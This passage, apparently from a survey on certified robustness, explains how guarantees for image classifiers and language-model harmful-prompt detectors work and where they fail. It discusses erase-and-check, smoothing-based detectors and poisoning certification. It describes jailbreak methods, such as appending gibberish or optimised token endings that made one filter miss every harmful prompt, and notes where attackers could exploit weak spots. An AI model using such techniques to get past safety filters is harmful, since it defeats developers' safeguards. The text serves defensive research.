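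One theorem concerns a deployed system that answers only when it can certify the input it receives at radius ε. If an attacker moved the original input by at most ε, the original lies within the certified radius of the received input. The network therefore gives both inputs the same answer, so the attack has no effect, although any mistake the network made on the original remains.

The other theorem concerns accuracy on future inputs from the same source as the test set. If an attacker changes each input by at most ε, accuracy can't fall below the certified accuracy, apart from sampling error in the test. For the constant classifier, the theorem guarantees only 10% accuracy. The theorem assumes that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters the true label. The second assumption isn't always safe at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid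 pictures.

Refusing uncertified inputs also makes a system less useful when nobody is attacking it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the best certified network would reject or mislabel 58% of unaltered pictures.

An attacker can make the system reject more inputs. In the number example, a ship at 0.3 is 0.7 from the boundary and passes the check. If the attacker moves it to 0.7, the classifier's answer is still correct, but the ship is now only 0.3 from the boundary, so the system refuses to answer. Only inputs that are robust at 2ε are safe from this attack. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful.

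Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematical result that a certified answer stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within ε. The two papers differ on how much that condition is worth in practice and on how people will interpret the word "guarantee". Cullen and colleagues fear that users will mistake a narrow guarantee for general protection and neglect other security measures, a situation they call "security theater". They answer the argument that partial protection is better than none by saying that such protection can breed complacency.

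The objection is strong for a camera on a street, because nothing limits an attacker to perturbations within ε, so the first theorem doesn't apply. The argument for a minimum requirement still holds, but such a requirement justifies rejecting a network that fails it much more than trusting one that passes.

### Erasing words from a prompt

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token cannot change by a tiny amount, so certificates for text cover a limited number of edits instead. Some cover only substitutions, while others use edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions.

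Attackers often don't need to hide their edits. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, and the person writing it doesn't care if it looks odd. One automated attack adds about 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, certify a filter against added tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, works as follows:

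1. The filter checks the prompt it receives.
2. The program erases up to d tokens in every way that the guarantee must cover, and the filter checks each shortened version.
3. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the program labels the whole prompt harmful.

If an attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the program must flag the attacked prompt too. The program doesn't have to check every sequence the attacker might have added. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 127 trillion possible three-token endings, but erasing one, two and three tokens from the end covers them all.

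The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the counts are:

| Where the added tokens can be | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 3 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 297 | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,750 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The figure of 166,750 is the number of ways to choose one, two or three tokens out of 100:

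100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,750

Covering six scattered tokens in a 100-token prompt requires checking about 1.27 billion versions of the prompt. In the paper's tests, a small classifier based on the language model DistilBERT took an average of 28 seconds per safe prompt to cover six. Those prompts must have been much shorter than 100 tokens, since the classifier could not have checked a billion versions in that time.

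The certified accuracy is unusually high because it equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter (on 520 prompts) and 100% with DistilBERT (on 120). Unlike an image classifier's certified accuracy, it does not fall as the attacker's budget grows. However, a larger budget makes the check slower and increases the risk of false alarms, because a safe prompt passes only if the filter clears every version of it. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

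The certificate covers only tokens added to a prompt, so it does not apply if an attacker rewords the request. The 520 harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a public set of mostly short, direct requests, and a filter may miss subtler requests more often.

Kumar and colleagues also tried faster variants of their defence that have no guarantee. On its own, the DistilBERT filter missed every harmful prompt with an optimised ending of 20 tokens. Checking a random 30% of each prompt's shortened versions caught over 90% of these prompts in less than 0.03 seconds. But the attack had targeted only the filter. The many broken image defences suggest that an attack on the filter and the checking procedure together would do better.

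### Voting on altered text

Randomised smoothing also works for text if the noise alters tokens instead of pixel values. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) compares a full smoothing certificate with a substitute that takes less compute and makes the certification decision from one noisy run. The classifier tested sorts news items into four topics and is based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019.

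| Edits allowed | Certified accuracy, full certificate | Certified accuracy, one-run substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The full certificate covers any edits, while the substitute covers only insertions. The substitute's guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average over many inputs. The designers set the substitute's confidence threshold by running the full certificate on a few hundred ordinary examples. With this threshold, an attack changes the answer and still gets approval for at most 5% of future inputs on average.

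On ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the substitute cut the number of network runs per picture from 2,000 to 51, while certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. But the average error rate holds only if the original inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the error rate can exceed 5% for some kinds of input, so an attacker who can choose which inputs to alter could concentrate on those.

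### How many words can change before the meaning does?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors of harmful prompts against substituted tokens. One version hides each token with probability β and measures how often the detector still flags the prompt. Let p be that share for the original prompt. If an attacker substitutes d tokens, the share is at least

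p − (1 − β^d)

The noise hides all d substituted tokens with probability β^d, and the detector then can't distinguish the original prompt from the attacked one. The proof assumes the worst possible detector output in every other case.

With β = 0.1 and two substitutions, β^d is 0.01. Even if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original prompt, the proof guarantees only that it flags at least 1% of the copies of the attacked prompt. That is too few to guarantee a majority vote, so Chen and colleagues label a prompt harmful if the flagged share exceeds 0.000046, or 46 copies in a million. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduces the average certified radius to zero.

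They chose the threshold using ordinary harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. That rate matters a great deal because so few flagged copies are enough to block a prompt.

A second version of the detector replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them. Built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests. The certificates use a million noisy copies of each prompt, ten times as many as Cohen and colleagues used for each image.

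A radius much larger than two tokens would often be wrong for such short requests. If a request is harmful only because it names a harmful action and a target, replacing those two words can make it harmless. A detector that still flagged it would be stable but mistaken, like the constant classifier. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens an attacker could replace in each request without removing the harmful meaning, and the average was 2.12.

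The certificates are therefore close to the limit for short prompts but fall behind for longer ones. When the researchers repeated each request five times, their estimate of the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while the certified radius for Llama 3 reached at most 6.84. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since changing "how to" to "how not to" takes one insertion, while a paraphrase may replace every word.

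The same paper tests attacks that add an ending. For a Llama 3 detector, the average radius was 6.41 tokens, but the radius counts substitutions within a region the defender has padded in advance. That does not certify the detector against an added ending of any given length.

### Guarantees that depend on an assumption about the attack

Some certificates for language models cover more realistic attacks by relying on an assumption that the defender can't check. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeds. If the attack fails on each altered copy with probability 0.8, it fails on at least five out of ten copies with probability 99.4%.

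That probability depends on the attack. The guarantee in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies only if the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails once at least k of its characters change. It doesn't cover text of any length that can still work after k or more characters change. A certificate for a norm ball needs no such condition on how an attack works.

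Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify language models against a set number of substituted words. Their method keeps a random selection of words, replaces the others with similar ones, and takes a vote over many versions. Let Δ be the chance that the selection includes at least one word the attacker changed. The certificate holds if the winning answer leads every other by more than

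2γΔ

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, represents how well the replacements preserve the meaning. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, the method keeps two, and the attacker changes two. Then Δ is about 0.19, so the winner needs a lead of 39 percentage points if γ is 1, but only 4 points if γ is 0.1. The guarantee is only as reliable as the value of γ, and an attacker will look for words whose replacements distort the meaning most.

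Wang and colleagues also use a language model to shorten the text to its most informative words, then calculate the certified radius for the shortened text. A change to the original text could alter which words the model picks, so the guarantee does not directly cover changes to what the user typed.

### From labels to generated text

The certificates above apply to a label, such as a news topic or a verdict on whether a prompt is harmful. Chen and colleagues describe how to extend theirs to a model's full answer, using a judge that decides whether the answer is safe, but they consider useful certificates of this kind hard to obtain with current methods. They certified the detectors instead. A harmful prompt that gets past a detector still reaches the model, and the certificate does not limit what the model then writes.

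*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training data instead of the input, so limiting changes to the prompt would not help. It explains why guarantees for classifiers do not carry over easily to text generation. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones, so a proof about the first token does not guarantee the rest of the answer.

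Stability is also the wrong goal for generated text. If an attack changes the first word of a refusal from "You" to "To", the answer has changed but may be just as safe. The paper therefore certifies that an attacker can't force particular harmful outputs, while allowing the wording to vary. It extends this guarantee from single tokens to phrases and conversations, but getting tight bounds by certifying a sequence token by token causes long delays.
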